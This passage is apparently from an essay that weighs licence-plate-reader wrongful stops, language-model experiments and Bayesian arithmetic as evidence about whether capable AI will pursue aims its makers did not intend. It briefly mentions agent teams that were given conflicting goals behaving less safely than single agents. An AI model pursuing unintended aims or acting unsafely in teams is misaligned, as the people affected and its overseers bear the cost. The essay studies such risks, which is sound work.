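Journalists and lawyers chose most of the plate-reader cases, which they noticed because something had visibly gone wrong. That is a poor way to find systems that competently pursue the wrong aim, since these can look as if they are working. Even Flock's matching rule became known mainly because one of the drivers was a motoring journalist who pressed the company for an explanation. Only two of the 36 wrongful stops and arrests on the Institute for Justice's list look like specification failures, but other drivers stopped under a loose rule may never have learned why.

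In the experiments on language models, Srinivasan and colleagues ran most combinations of model and team about 30 times, so they know how many runs went well. Nobody knows the equivalent number for wrongful stops. But they chose tasks on which earlier work had found teams to be less safe, and they deliberately gave the agents conflicting goals. Their results can therefore show that teams sometimes behave worse than single agents, and can help explain why, but not how often this happens in the companies that use such teams.

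More capable AI would avoid many of the mistakes in the plate-reader cases. In the Aurora case, a general-purpose model with access to the theft record could have flagged that police were looking for a motorcycle. The people who supervise AI will improve much less. An officer, a driver and an office worker using an AI agent all have the same limited attention, so findings about human supervisors should apply to future systems better than findings about cameras.

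Evidence should raise our confidence in a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Cameras would misread muddy plates whether or not very capable AI will tend to pursue aims its makers did not intend. If the record of wrongful stops is 1.1 times as likely when that claim about AI is true, someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance should raise it to about 52 percent.

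Police in Sherwood, Arkansas, used Flock cameras for three years without a final written policy, which is evidence that organisations will often put AI to use before they have worked out how to check it. If such a record is four times as likely when this claim is true as when it is false, someone who gave the claim a 50 percent chance should now give it 80 percent. Both ratios are guesses, and four is probably too high, because reporters look for careless police departments and seldom write about careful ones.
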